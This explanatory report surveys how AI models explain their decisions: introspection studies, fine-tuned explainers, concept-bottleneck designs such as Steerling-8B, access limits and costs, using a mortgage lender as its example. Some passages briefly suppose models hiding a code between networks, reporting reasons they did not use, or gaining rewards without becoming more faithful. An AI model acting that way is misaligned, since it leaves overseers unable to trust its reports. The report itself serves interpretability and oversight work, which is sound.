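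The team then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had received about itself. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to comparisons of this kind because two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, which could give one an advantage without any introspection. However, Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour through further training, without telling it what had changed, and its predictions followed the new behaviour. Fixed differences between models don't easily explain this result.

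The most likely mechanism is *self-simulation*, in which the model internally computes its reply to the imagined prompt and then derives the property in question from that reply. This would show what the model would do but not why, though the lender could still use it. If the model could accurately simulate its decision on the same form with another postcode, it could report that the postcode mattered, even if it retained nothing from the original decision. But the models failed to predict features of long outputs such as stories, so they might also struggle to simulate a decision that followed pages of reasoning.

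Li and colleagues asked about activations as well as behaviour, and the trained copy generally did better than unrelated models. This fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that models' own explanations had a small advantage over those of other models.

The main evidence against privileged access comes from a dispute about *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Its example is a model that correctly infers its own temperature from a sentence it wrote.

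Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that under this definition, someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer would be introspecting. They propose a stricter definition, which requires the model's method to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

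Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate than chance, and no more accurate than other models shown the same request and sentence.

This result is a weak argument against the fine-tuning studies. Song and colleagues did not train the models for the task, and they acknowledge that Binder and colleagues found evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask about. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the model can infer it only from how unlikely the chosen words were.

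One of the positive results may not meet this stricter definition, however. Llama 3 8B explained the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B did. If another model can do equally well with the same compute, the copy's ability doesn't count as introspection. The copy may outperform less similar models because its activations resemble those of Llama 3.1 8B, as any closely related model's would.

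*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes newer results that also call for caution. In one study, tools that put a model's activations into words did not help investigators predict its behaviour in changed situations any better than transcripts alone. Another study showed that explainers could pass standard tests of such tools without seeing the activations. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

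The lender can reasonably start from a copy of its own model, since this has usually worked at least as well as the alternatives. It should judge the explainer by its accuracy on held-out forms, because the shared weights don't guarantee that its reports are right.

### Does the report still describe the original model?

Fine-tuning a model to report on its decisions may also change those decisions, if the same weights produce both. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers can make a model's behaviour and its self-description agree by changing either one. If a mortgage model used postcodes but reported that it ignored them, the lender could train it to report using them or to stop using them. Both would improve a score for agreement, but after the second, the report would not describe how the model had made its earlier decisions.

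Training on reports can also change behaviour unintentionally. Binder and colleagues noticed that Llama behaved slightly differently after it had learned to predict its own behaviour, so they trained GPT-4o on Llama's new behaviour to keep the comparison fair.

The problem is more serious for the results on disclosure. Cheah and colleagues measured which insertions changed the untrained model's answers and kept using those labels as the model changed. An insertion that changed an answer at the start might no longer do so by the end. They computed the final scores by comparing the trained model's explanations with its current answers. If those answers had come to match the old labels more closely, Phi-CCT could have risen even without better disclosure. They did not measure this shift, but they suggest recomputing the labels during training.

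Hase and Potts tried to limit such changes by including some of the model's original answers in the training data, and the model's accuracy usually moved by only one or two points. But a model can keep the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Because their model writes its reasoning before its answer, the new reasoning may also affect how it reaches that answer.

Freezing the original model, as Li and colleagues did, avoids the problem because training the explainer cannot change the model that makes the decisions. But the mortgage decisions and their explanations would then come from different sets of weights, so the lender would need to retrain or at least retest the explainer whenever it updated the mortgage model.

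If the lender preferred a single model for both tasks, it could run a few thousand old applications through the model before and after training and count how many decisions changed. It would then have to repeat the postcode reruns on the new version, because refusals could change for particular areas even if the overall rate stayed the same. Even when the original model is frozen, Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against direct experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

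## What makes a model self-explaining by design?

A self-explaining model computes its decision from its explanation. In the itemised output from the mortgage example, location contributed −3 to a total of −2, so the lender can work out that removing this entry would make the total +1, without rerunning the form. A model trained to report its reasons can still decide without using those reports, so the lender has to check them by experiment.

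Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose that the parts of such a model that a person can read must lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them directly changes the output. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B at Guide Labs, add a numerical requirement. When someone makes an edit, the change in score predicted by the explanation must match the actual change to within a stated tolerance. For a simple sum, the two match exactly. Some designs meet the first requirement but fall far short of the second.

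### Deciding from selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model from two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of the words, and a decider sees only those words. If zₜ is 1 when the selector keeps word t and 0 when it drops it, then

Select: z ~ p(z | x)

Decide: y = enc(words of x with zₜ = 1)

where enc is the decider. The selected words are the explanation.

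Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The training data contain only texts and correct answers, y\*, and both networks learn together to reduce the average of

Cost = ‖y − y\*‖² + λ₁ · Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ · Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty for every selected word, and the third adds one each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Selecting three consecutive words in the middle of a text adds 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting three separate words adds 3λ₁ + 6λ₂. There are too many possible selections to average over them all, so the team sampled a few for each text.

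The model was tested on beer reviews, which average 145 words and give separate ratings for features such as look and smell. One reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look, describing "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In 994 other reviews, people had marked which feature each sentence described. When the model predicted the rating for look, it selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences about look. For an attention model that selected a similar number of words, the figure was 80.6%. Ratings for different features were strongly correlated, so a model could have partly predicted the rating for look from words about smell, but this one rarely relied on them.

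The decider sees only the words the selector passes on, but the choice of words can act as a code between the two networks. Suppose the selector passes on the debts line of a mortgage form when the applicant lives in a disfavoured postcode, and the income line otherwise. The decider can then learn to decline whenever it receives a debts line, whatever the amount. The highlighted text would be about debts even though the decision was based on the postcode.

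Joint training allows this because it rewards both networks for the same accurate prediction. The penalties don't prevent it, since a single line of a form is already short and unbroken. Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable, but that assumption fails when the selection is a code. Their results suggest that the beer review model did not use a crude code, such as selecting a comma for good ratings and a full stop for bad ones, but a code could also use relevant words. The lender could test for such a code by changing the amount in the selected debts line and giving the line directly to the decider. If even tiny debts led to a refusal, the amount was not the reason.

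### Writing the explanation first and hiding the input

In the explain-first pipeline from e-SNLI, one model writes an explanation of the input, p(z | x), and a second model makes the decision from that explanation alone, p(y | z). The second model therefore receives sentences rather than words selected from the input.

Label leakage is a problem here too. If the first model writes "This application fails our debt criteria", the second can just copy the verdict. The decision then depends on the explanation, but the explanation need not contain the reason for the decision.

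The pipeline also does not meet the numerical requirement. If an employee changes "debts take up 45% of income" to "30%", they have to run the second model to find out whether it will approve the loan. To make the effect of an edit predictable, designers usually replace the sentences with numbers that the model adds up.

### Adding up weighted concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from linear regression, in which each input has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of the weighted inputs. People can follow such a model because the inputs are meaningful to them, each weight shows the direction and size of an input's effect, and the effects are added without interacting. The two researchers then replaced the raw inputs with concepts and used a neural network to compute new weights for every case, which gives the sum of products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) introduced earlier.

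This flexibility could make the model's explanations misleading. The network that sets the weight on debts takes the whole form as input, so the weight could be −1 for most applicants and −4 for those from disfavoured postcodes. The output would list "debt burden −4" and the sum would be correct, but the postcode's influence would not be shown. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, their model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network.

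This is why they require the weights to change only gradually between similar inputs. They encourage this with a penalty in the training loss:

Loss = prediction error + λ · ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) is how the output responds to small changes in the input, Jₕ(x) is how the concepts respond to them, and θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) is how the output would respond if the weights stayed fixed. If the weight on debts changed with the postcode, the first and third would differ, and the penalty would discourage this. A larger λ makes the weights more stable but may reduce accuracy.

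The penalty gives the lender only limited protection. It discourages unstable weights but does not forbid them, and it covers only small changes to the input, while a change of postcode may be a large one. The concepts can also change abruptly between similar applicants, and the explanation would change with them.

The model also needs a set of concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would prefer to get them from experts, such as doctors who look for irregular edges on a tumour. Otherwise the model learns its own. Training then requires that the concepts retain enough information to reconstruct the input and that each input uses only a few of them. Learned concepts have no names, so people have to interpret them by looking at the examples that activate them most. On images of handwritten digits, one learned concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

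### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* starts with the names. Gao and colleagues credit Koh and colleagues (2020) with the first formal version, in which one network predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen, and a second predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

c = φ(x), then y = ψ(c)

If ψ is linear, each concept has the same weight for every applicant, so the postcode can't alter how much debts count. If the first network wrongly detects missed payments, the employee can also correct the mistake by setting that concept to zero and rerunning the second network.

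The lender would have to label its training forms with concepts as well as outcomes. The model also couldn't use any information that its concepts don't cover, which may make its predictions less accurate. For example, it couldn't take irregular income into account if no concept described it.

Later designs recover some of that accuracy by adding a side channel, u, for information that no named concept covers, so that y = ψ(c, u). Gao and colleagues still count these as interpretable by design, but say they give up some fidelity for capability. The postcode could now influence the decision through u. Some designers train the side channel to contain nothing about the named concepts. This stops u from duplicating the concepts, but it wouldn't keep out a postcode that no concept describes.

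### How Steerling-8B splits a score

Steerling-8B applies this idea to text generation. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. For each position, the main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would pass h straight to an output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Guide Labs inserted a concept layer between the two that splits h into

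h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + û + ε

Each Kᵢ is a learned vector for a named concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model detects that concept. The second part, û, is a similar sum over concepts without labels, and the residual, ε, is whatever is left.

The output layer is linear, so the score for a token also splits into a sum. If W is the output layer's vector for that token, then

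Score = k₁(K₁·W) + k₂(K₂·W) + … + û·W + ε·W

In an invented example, the score for the token "Declined" might break down as follows:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| High debts | 1.8 |
| Short employment | 0.9 |
| Large deposit | −0.4 |
| Remainder (everything without a name) | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.8 |

Suppose the token "Approved" scores 1.5 and none of that comes from the debts concept or the remainder. "Declined" scores higher, so the model outputs it. If the lender sets only the debts concept to zero, "Declined" falls to 1.0 and the output switches to "Approved". If the lender removes the remainder instead, "Declined" scores 2.3, which is still higher than "Approved", so the named concepts are enough to explain this refusal.

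The parts would add up to 2.8 even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If the named concepts contributed 0.3 and the residual 2.5, the explanation would leave out most of what produced the decision. An edit also works only if the residual stays fixed, because recalculating the residual afterwards would cancel the edit.

The model has about 135,000 concepts. Of these, 33,732 are named, and the other 101,196 have no label in the training data and are formed by the model during training. The paper refers to over 33,000 concepts in one place, counting only the named ones, and to over a hundred thousand in another. In the later stages of training, the team limited each prediction to the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones.

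### Where the concept names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Madsen and colleagues built one with language models. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a model tag each passage with topics, purpose, tone and other features. This produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that seemed incoherent. A language model named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. The team also added some labels by hand, including 38 for references to demographic groups.

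The team then trained a smaller model to label the roughly 11 billion passages in Steerling-8B's training data. Another language model rated how relevant those labels were to passages the smaller model had not been trained on. The average rating was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present, so many labels described their passages only loosely.

People checked a sample of the names. Nine participants saw word lists for 100 concepts, each made up of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with that concept. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and judged the list incoherent in 17%. Eight participants then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72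 or less. The names therefore describe the labelled text fairly well, but this study didn't test what the concepts encode inside the trained model.

During training, the model learns to detect the labelled concepts as well as to predict text. A label covers a whole passage and doesn't say which words express the concept, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

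If the model detects "mortgage lending" with a strength of 0.5 at each of two tokens and 0 elsewhere, the probability for the passage is 0.75. The actual calculation uses only the tokens the model has to fill in.

### Editing a concept

A user can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model generates text, without retraining it. To strengthen one, the software adds the concept's vector to the main network's activations, starting at a chosen layer:

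h ← h + γe

where e is the vector scaled to length 1 and γ sets the strength. To suppress a concept, the software subtracts the vector in the same way and also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept favours:

Score ← Score − s · max(0, e·W)

The maximum prevents changes to the probabilities of other tokens. Without it, suppressing a concept for academic and commercial publishing made the model more likely to write "problem" and "breakpoints".

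These edits are less predictable than setting a concept to zero in the table. The added vector passes through later layers of the main network before it reaches the concept layer, so its effect isn't a simple sum. In the first version of the model, about a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. The team then trained the model to respond to these edits.

It tested strengthening on 72 concepts. A language model scored each generated text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

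| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no edit | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| First version, concept strengthened | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, concept strengthened | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Strengthening a concept brought it into the text more reliably than asking for it in the prompt, but the writing was worse. The lender would instead want to suppress any concept for location and see whether the decision changed. These scores don't cover that use. An unchanged decision also wouldn't show that the postcode had no influence, because its influence could pass through other concepts or the remainder.

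### Do the concepts survive at scale?

Guide Labs devised the measures of interpretability and ran all the tests itself. To find how much the concept layer lowers performance, the team trained small models with and without it on the same data, and found the small, steady loss described earlier. One reason the loss doesn't grow is that the list of named concepts stays the same size while the rest of the model gets larger. The concept layer held about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and about 4% in Steerling-8B.

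The paper reports a range of three orders of magnitude in computation, but its direct comparison of models with and without a concept layer covers only small models, whose listed computing budgets differ by a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used far more computation, but there is no otherwise identical model without a concept layer to compare it with. Comparing it with other companies' models can't isolate the layer's effect because their training data and methods also differed.

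The team also measured interpretability. *Concept contribution* is the share of a score that comes from concepts instead of the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Concept contribution = (|named| + |unlabelled|) / (|named| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

For *concept alignment*, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens that the concept favours most. The *independence loss* measures how much the named and unlabelled parts overlap, and lower values are better.

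| Measure | After main training | After further training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Independence loss | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

All these measures improved with computing power in the small models, as did their accuracy in detecting named concepts. Curves fitted to those models predicted a concept contribution of 91.5% and an alignment of 3.87 for Steerling-8B. The team measured slightly worse values, 87.6% and 3.77, after further training. Instruction training, which teaches the model to answer requests, then increased the overlap between named and unlabelled concepts. The paper's text reports this as a decrease in the independence loss, but its table shows an increase.

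The 89.3% includes unlabelled concepts, so the share of each decision that people can read may be smaller. If the remainder of 0.5 in the earlier example consists of 0.4 from unlabelled concepts and 0.1 from the residual, the concept contribution is (2.3 + 0.4) / 2.8, or 96%. It would also be 96% if named concepts contributed only 0.3 and unlabelled ones 2.4. The lender would need the share for named concepts alone.

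Removing the residual would make the concept contribution 100% by definition. But when the designers tried this on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual but randomly switched it off during training so that the model would learn to rely on it less.

### What can still hide behind a concept

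The concept layer explains how concepts become a score, but a large, opaque network still turns the form into concepts. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues make this criticism of interpretable designs in general. One of their examples is a network that answers questions by assembling a readable program from steps such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number". Each step is a small neural network, and nothing guarantees that it does what its name says.

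The Guide Labs team replies that it guarantees answers to particular questions and does not claim that people can understand the whole model. Steerling-8B can also estimate which input words mattered by measuring how a score changes as each word moves from a blank to its actual value. Its training used blanks throughout, so they are a more natural baseline for it than for most language models. The lender could use this method to check whether the postcode influenced the score, although the result would be an estimate, whereas the concept layer divides the score exactly.

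A concept may also encode more than its name suggests, which is called *concept leakage*. The team's example is a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. In the lender's case, the model might detect "high debts" more strongly when the applicant lives in a disfavoured postcode. The name would then mislead the loan officer, even though setting the concept to zero would change the score by exactly the predicted amount.

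The team tries to make each concept match its name by replacing the model's detected concepts with the labelled ones during part of training. In a small trial, phasing out this replacement too early reduced concept alignment from about 3.7 to 2.6 but did not affect performance. The team therefore waited until the later stages of training to phase it out completely, and alignment held steady. But alignment measures only which words a concept promotes, so a debts concept could promote the right words and still respond to postcodes.

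Many of Steerling-8B's concepts also describe the topic of a passage. The largest contribution to the word "Declined" might come from a concept such as "mortgage lending", which could be accurate without explaining to the applicant why the loan was refused. A lender that wanted reasons would need concepts designed for its own decisions.

### Turning the output into sentences

Apart from pipelines that write their explanation first, most of these models output highlighted words or a list of concepts with numbers. The lender would have to turn that into sentences. A template can do so without adding anything:

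> High debts added 1.8 to the refusal score, and short employment added 0.9. A large deposit subtracted 0.4. Unnamed factors added 0.5.

Few applicants would find this helpful. A language model could rewrite it as "We declined your application because your debts are too high for your income, and you have not been in your job for long." This is easier to read, but it omits the deposit and the unnamed factors and adds a comparison with income. When Hong and Roth had a language model rewrite their templated explanations, most of the benefit to observers disappeared.

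The Guide Labs team leaves this step to future work and suggests translating Steerling-8B's output into natural language that stays grounded in the underlying numbers. Until then, the lender could keep the itemised scores alongside any rewritten explanation so that a loan officer can check the explanation against the scores.

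## What does each approach cost, what can it explain and what access does it need?

The lender can produce itemised scores like these only with a model built to give them. If it rents a general model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it sends in text, gets text back and never sees the numbers inside the model. This rules out some kinds of explanation, whatever they would cost.

### Levels of access

| Level of access | What the lender can do |
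|---|---|
| Text in and out | Ask for reasons and rerun the model on changed applications |
| A fine-tuning service | Train a version of the model on explanations, using the developer's computers |
| Weights and activations | Keep the model indefinitely, train it towards any goal, and read or change its activations |
| Control of pretraining | Build a general language model whose predictions pass through named concepts |

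Prompting a model for an explanation requires only the ability to send it text and read its replies. The most useful check on that explanation requires the same access, because the lender can change the postcode on an application and rerun it without seeing the model's weights.

To fine-tune an explainer, the lender needs a model it can train, which can be different from the model that makes the decisions. Creating the training examples may require more access to the deciding model, depending on which questions the explainer is trained to answer. For questions about hints, Li and colleagues only had to compare a model's answers with and without one line of text. A lender could collect similar data about postcodes from a rented model. For questions about features and altered activations, they had to read and replace numbers inside the model, which a text interface does not allow.

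The lender can train a copy of the deciding model only if the developer offers that exact model for fine-tuning.

The access a self-explaining model requires depends on its size. The lender could train a small concept bottleneck model for mortgage forms from scratch. Most organisations could not train a general language model like Steerling-8B, because its designers built the concepts into the training data, architecture and loss from the start.

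### What developers allow

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one on 7 May 2026, and from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on 2 July. The remaining customers lose access on 6 January 2027.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed nine models for fine-tuning, none of them from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families. By late November, a later version of the price list, *Flagship models*, listed only two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI will shut down both models and all their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. If the lender trained an explainer on the last possible day, it could use the explainer for little more than a week.

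According to the software company Tessl (2026), business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock after OpenAI announced the closure of its fine-tuning service. The lender would have to check whether these services offered the particular model that decides its applications. It would not have this problem with an open model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train it.

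Open models also give researchers access to raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide or encrypt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could compare explanations with complete reasoning only for the open Qwen 3 models. For the commercial reasoning models, only the number of reasoning tokens was available.

### When the model that decided is gone

Developers also withdraw models, sometimes within two years of release. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. If GPT-5 had declined a mortgage and the applicant complained the following year, the lender could no longer prompt the model for an explanation or run the best check, which is to resubmit the application with a different postcode.

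OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. However, its table shows only three months between the notice and the shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

A replacement model would have only the saved text to go on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives some idea of how much this weakens explanations, by swapping those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The normalised simulatability gain was 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points lower with the other model's explanation, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. The largest drop, from 31.6% to 22.7%, was for GPT-5.2 without hidden reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how well a newer model from the same developer would explain its predecessor's decisions.

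A provider can also change the model behind a name. For its cybersecurity models, OpenAI offers names that it redirects to newer models as they come out. If the lender used such a name, it might unknowingly ask a newer model to explain an older model's decision. The lender should record the exact version behind each decision, request the explanation when the decision is made, and run any tests while the model is still available. With an open model, it can save the weights and rerun the decision years later.

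### The price of a prompted explanation

Prompting needs almost no preparation, so most of its cost comes from producing each explanation. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough conversion of 0.75 English words per token, so an explanation of 135 words, the average for the Qwen 3 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, is about 180 tokens long. If the application, the decision and the request for reasons add up to another 1,000 tokens, the model has to read those 1,000 tokens and write about 180 for each explanation.

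Two mid-priced models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, each cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The companies' most capable public models cost four times as much. OpenAI charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. Explaining one million decisions would then cost:

| | Mid-priced model | Most capable model |
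|---|---|---|
| Reading (1 billion tokens) | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Writing the explanations (180 million tokens) | $1,800 | $7,200 |
| Total without hidden reasoning | $3,800 | $15,200 |
| Hidden reasoning (about 963 million tokens) | $9,600 | $38,500 |
| Total with hidden reasoning | $13,400 | $53,700 |

The last two rows matter because developers charge for hidden reasoning as if it were part of the reply, as eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes for that model. The table assumes 722 words of reasoning per explanation, the average for the Qwen 3 models. Those models reasoned about the decision as well as the explanation, so a model that only had to explain might need less reasoning.

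Both companies halve their prices for requests that don't need an immediate answer. Even at full price, an explanation costs about 0.4 to 5.4 cents, which is negligible compared with the value of a mortgage.

### The price of checking it

Checking an explanation can cost much more than writing it. Suppose the lender tests five entries on a form (postcode, debts, income, length of employment and deposit) by changing one at a time. It runs the original form and each of the five changed versions ten times to allow for randomness, making 60 runs. At 1,000 tokens per run, these would cost 12 cents on the mid-priced model, about 30 times as much as the explanation without hidden reasoning. They would cost about 70 cents if the model reasoned before each decision at the length assumed above.

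Testing all one million decisions in this way would cost $120,000 without reasoning and about $700,000 with it. Testing a random sample of 2,000 would cost $240 without reasoning and about $1,400 with it. If the postcode determined the outcome of one application in a hundred, the sample would contain about 20 such cases, enough to reveal the problem but not to identify every affected applicant. Staff would also have to choose the changes and make sure the altered forms were realistic.

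A prediction test also needs a lot of computing. In a full test like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, five observers each make two predictions for each of 7,000 pairs of cases, one with the explanation and one without. That comes to 70,000 predictions per model, plus the model's own answers.

In initial experiments by the same team, explanations tended to help observers more when the model had expressed greater confidence in its decision. If this also held for mortgages, the lender could start by checking decisions where the model was less confident. It would still need to check some confident decisions, since a model could be confident because of the postcode.

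### The price of training an explainer

Most of the work in preparing a fine-tuned explainer is collecting examples. If each of e-SNLI's 570,000 explanations took two minutes to write, the set took 19,000 hours. At the prices above, a mid-priced model could now write the same number for about $2,200, but they would only be plausible reasons for the labels.

Sets of measured examples are smaller, but the examples have to come from experiments on the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used sets of 6,000 examples, and the inserted text changed the answer in half of them. Changed answers can be rare. If only 2% of the lender's changes altered a decision, the lender would need about 150,000 reruns to find 3,000 that did. The reruns would cost about $300 on the mid-priced model, or $1,700 with hidden reasoning. The lender would have to pay this again for each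 new model.

Training an explainer from a copy of the model under study can reduce the amount of data it needs. When Li and colleagues trained explainers on 0.8% of their examples of Llama 3.1 8B's features, about 32,000 in total, the copy of Llama reached 71% of the score it achieved with all the data. Qwen 3 8B, trained on the same set, reached 35% of its own full-data score, which was lower than Llama's.

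The training itself is comparatively cheap. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* limited its models to 8 billion parameters so that each could train on a single graphics processor. At OpenAI's price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, one pass through 6,000 examples as long as the lender's would cost about $180. A million explanations from the trained model would cost about $5,200. Prompting the newer GPT-6.2 Sol without hidden reasoning would cost less, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it improves the explanations.

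### The price of a self-explaining model

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion:

6 × 8 billion × 1.35 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²² operations

Training Steerling-8B would take about five years on a processor that sustained 400 trillion operations per second, or about two days on 1,000 such processors. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so an ordinary model of the same size would need about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations to read and explain one million mortgage decisions. Training Steerling-8B took about 3,400 times as many operations. The training estimate leaves out the work of labelling over a trillion tokens of text with concepts.

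Once such a model exists, each explanation costs almost nothing, because the model already calculates the concept scores to make its decision. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer, already a small part of Steerling-8B, to make up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. If the lender used another model to turn the scores into prose, that would cost about as much as prompting. The lender would also still have to pay to check that the concepts match their names.

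A small self-explaining model is far cheaper to train. For a mortgage model with a few dozen concepts, the main expense would probably be labelling old applications with those concepts, and computing power would be a minor cost.

### What each approach can explain

A model can write an explanation for nearly any decision that someone can describe to it, from a mortgage refusal to its choice of words in a letter. The employee can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether the deposit mattered or what the applicant could change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* counts this among the main advantages of prompted explanations. But the paper's tests cover choices between two options, and it describes extending its measure to free text as an open problem, so there is less evidence about whether a model can explain its wording of a letter.

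An explanation is also less useful for predicting decisions in cases that differ more from the one it explains. The same team let the paired cases differ in up to one, three or five features, and the simulatability gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as the limit rose. An explanation of one refusal might therefore help a loan officer predict the decision for a similar applicant with slightly lower debts, but help less for someone with a different job, income and deposit.

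A fine-tuned explainer covers a narrower range. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of three kinds of question. On questions about altered activations, training raised Qwen 3 8B's share of fully correct answers from 5.0% to 64.0%, so fine-tuning can produce some explanations that prompting rarely can. But the training often does not carry over to other kinds of influence. The explainer's ability to handle follow-up questions depends on how much of its general writing ability it keeps after training.

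A self-explaining model explains every decision in the same form, but only with the concepts its designers chose. If none of those concepts describes location, the postcode's influence can appear only under other concepts. The lender can test a concept's effect by setting it to zero and recalculating the score.

Steerling-8B can also trace an output to related passages in its training data. Madsen and colleagues suggest doing this to investigate an unwanted output before suppressing the concept behind it. A prompted model might generate a plausible description of the kind of text it was trained on, but it has no index of that text to search.

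### Decisions by other systems

Many lenders use scoring programs that take in numbers and return a number, so nobody can ask these programs for an explanation in words. The lender could give a language model the application and the score and ask it to explain the score, but the model would have only the program's inputs and outputs. Its explanation would be a guess unless the lender also supplied measurements of how the score changed on altered applications.

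The lender could also train an explainer on those measurements, which might be worthwhile if the scoring program were slow or expensive to run. If it were fast, the lender could rerun it for each applicant and put the result into a fixed sentence.

A self-explaining model can only replace the scoring program, not explain it. Replacing it may be the simplest solution for forms with few meaningful entries, as Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest suggest.

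### Effects on the decisions themselves

Asking for reasons after a decision cannot change that decision, but it can affect later ones in the same conversation, because the model's input for the next application includes the earlier explanation. After writing that one applicant's debts were too high, the model might give more weight to the next applicant's debts. The lender can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each application.

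Fine-tuning can change a model's decisions if the same weights produce both the decisions and the explanations. Using a separate explainer avoids this. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* did not measure whether its models became better or worse at their original tasks, and it warns that the training may also have affected calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The paper suggests adding a reward for task performance, but cautions that this could make training unstable or give the model new ways to earn rewards without becoming more faithful.

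Switching to a self-explaining model means that a different model makes the decisions, so some applicants may get a different decision than they would have from the old model. The new model may also be less accurate, as Steerling-8B's slightly lower benchmark results suggest, so the lender would need to compare both models on past applications before switching.

| | Prompted explanation | Fine-tuned explainer | Self-explaining model |
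|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text in and out | A model the lender can train, plus activations for questions about a model's internals | Control of training, including pretraining for a general language model |
| Preparation | A prompt | Thousands of measured examples, or up to hundreds of thousands of written ones | Concept labels and full training, from a small task model to 6.5 × 10²² operations for Steerling-8B |
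| Cost per explanation | About 0.4 to 5.4 cents | Similar to prompting | Almost nothing, unless another model turns the scores into prose |
| Main checks | Reruns with changed inputs | Reruns on new cases, repeated when the deciding model changes | Tests of whether concepts match their names |
| Range | Almost any decision, with less evidence for free text | Mainly the kinds of question in its training data | Every decision, but only in terms of its named concepts |
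| Follow-up questions | Yes, in words | Depends on the training | By changing concepts and recalculating |
| Decisions by a system that does not generate text | From the system's inputs and outputs only | Possible if the lender can experiment on the system | Only by replacing the system |
| Effect on decisions | None on the decision explained | Possible, unless a separate model explains | A new model makes the decisions, perhaps less accurately |

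## Which approach fits which use of an explanation?

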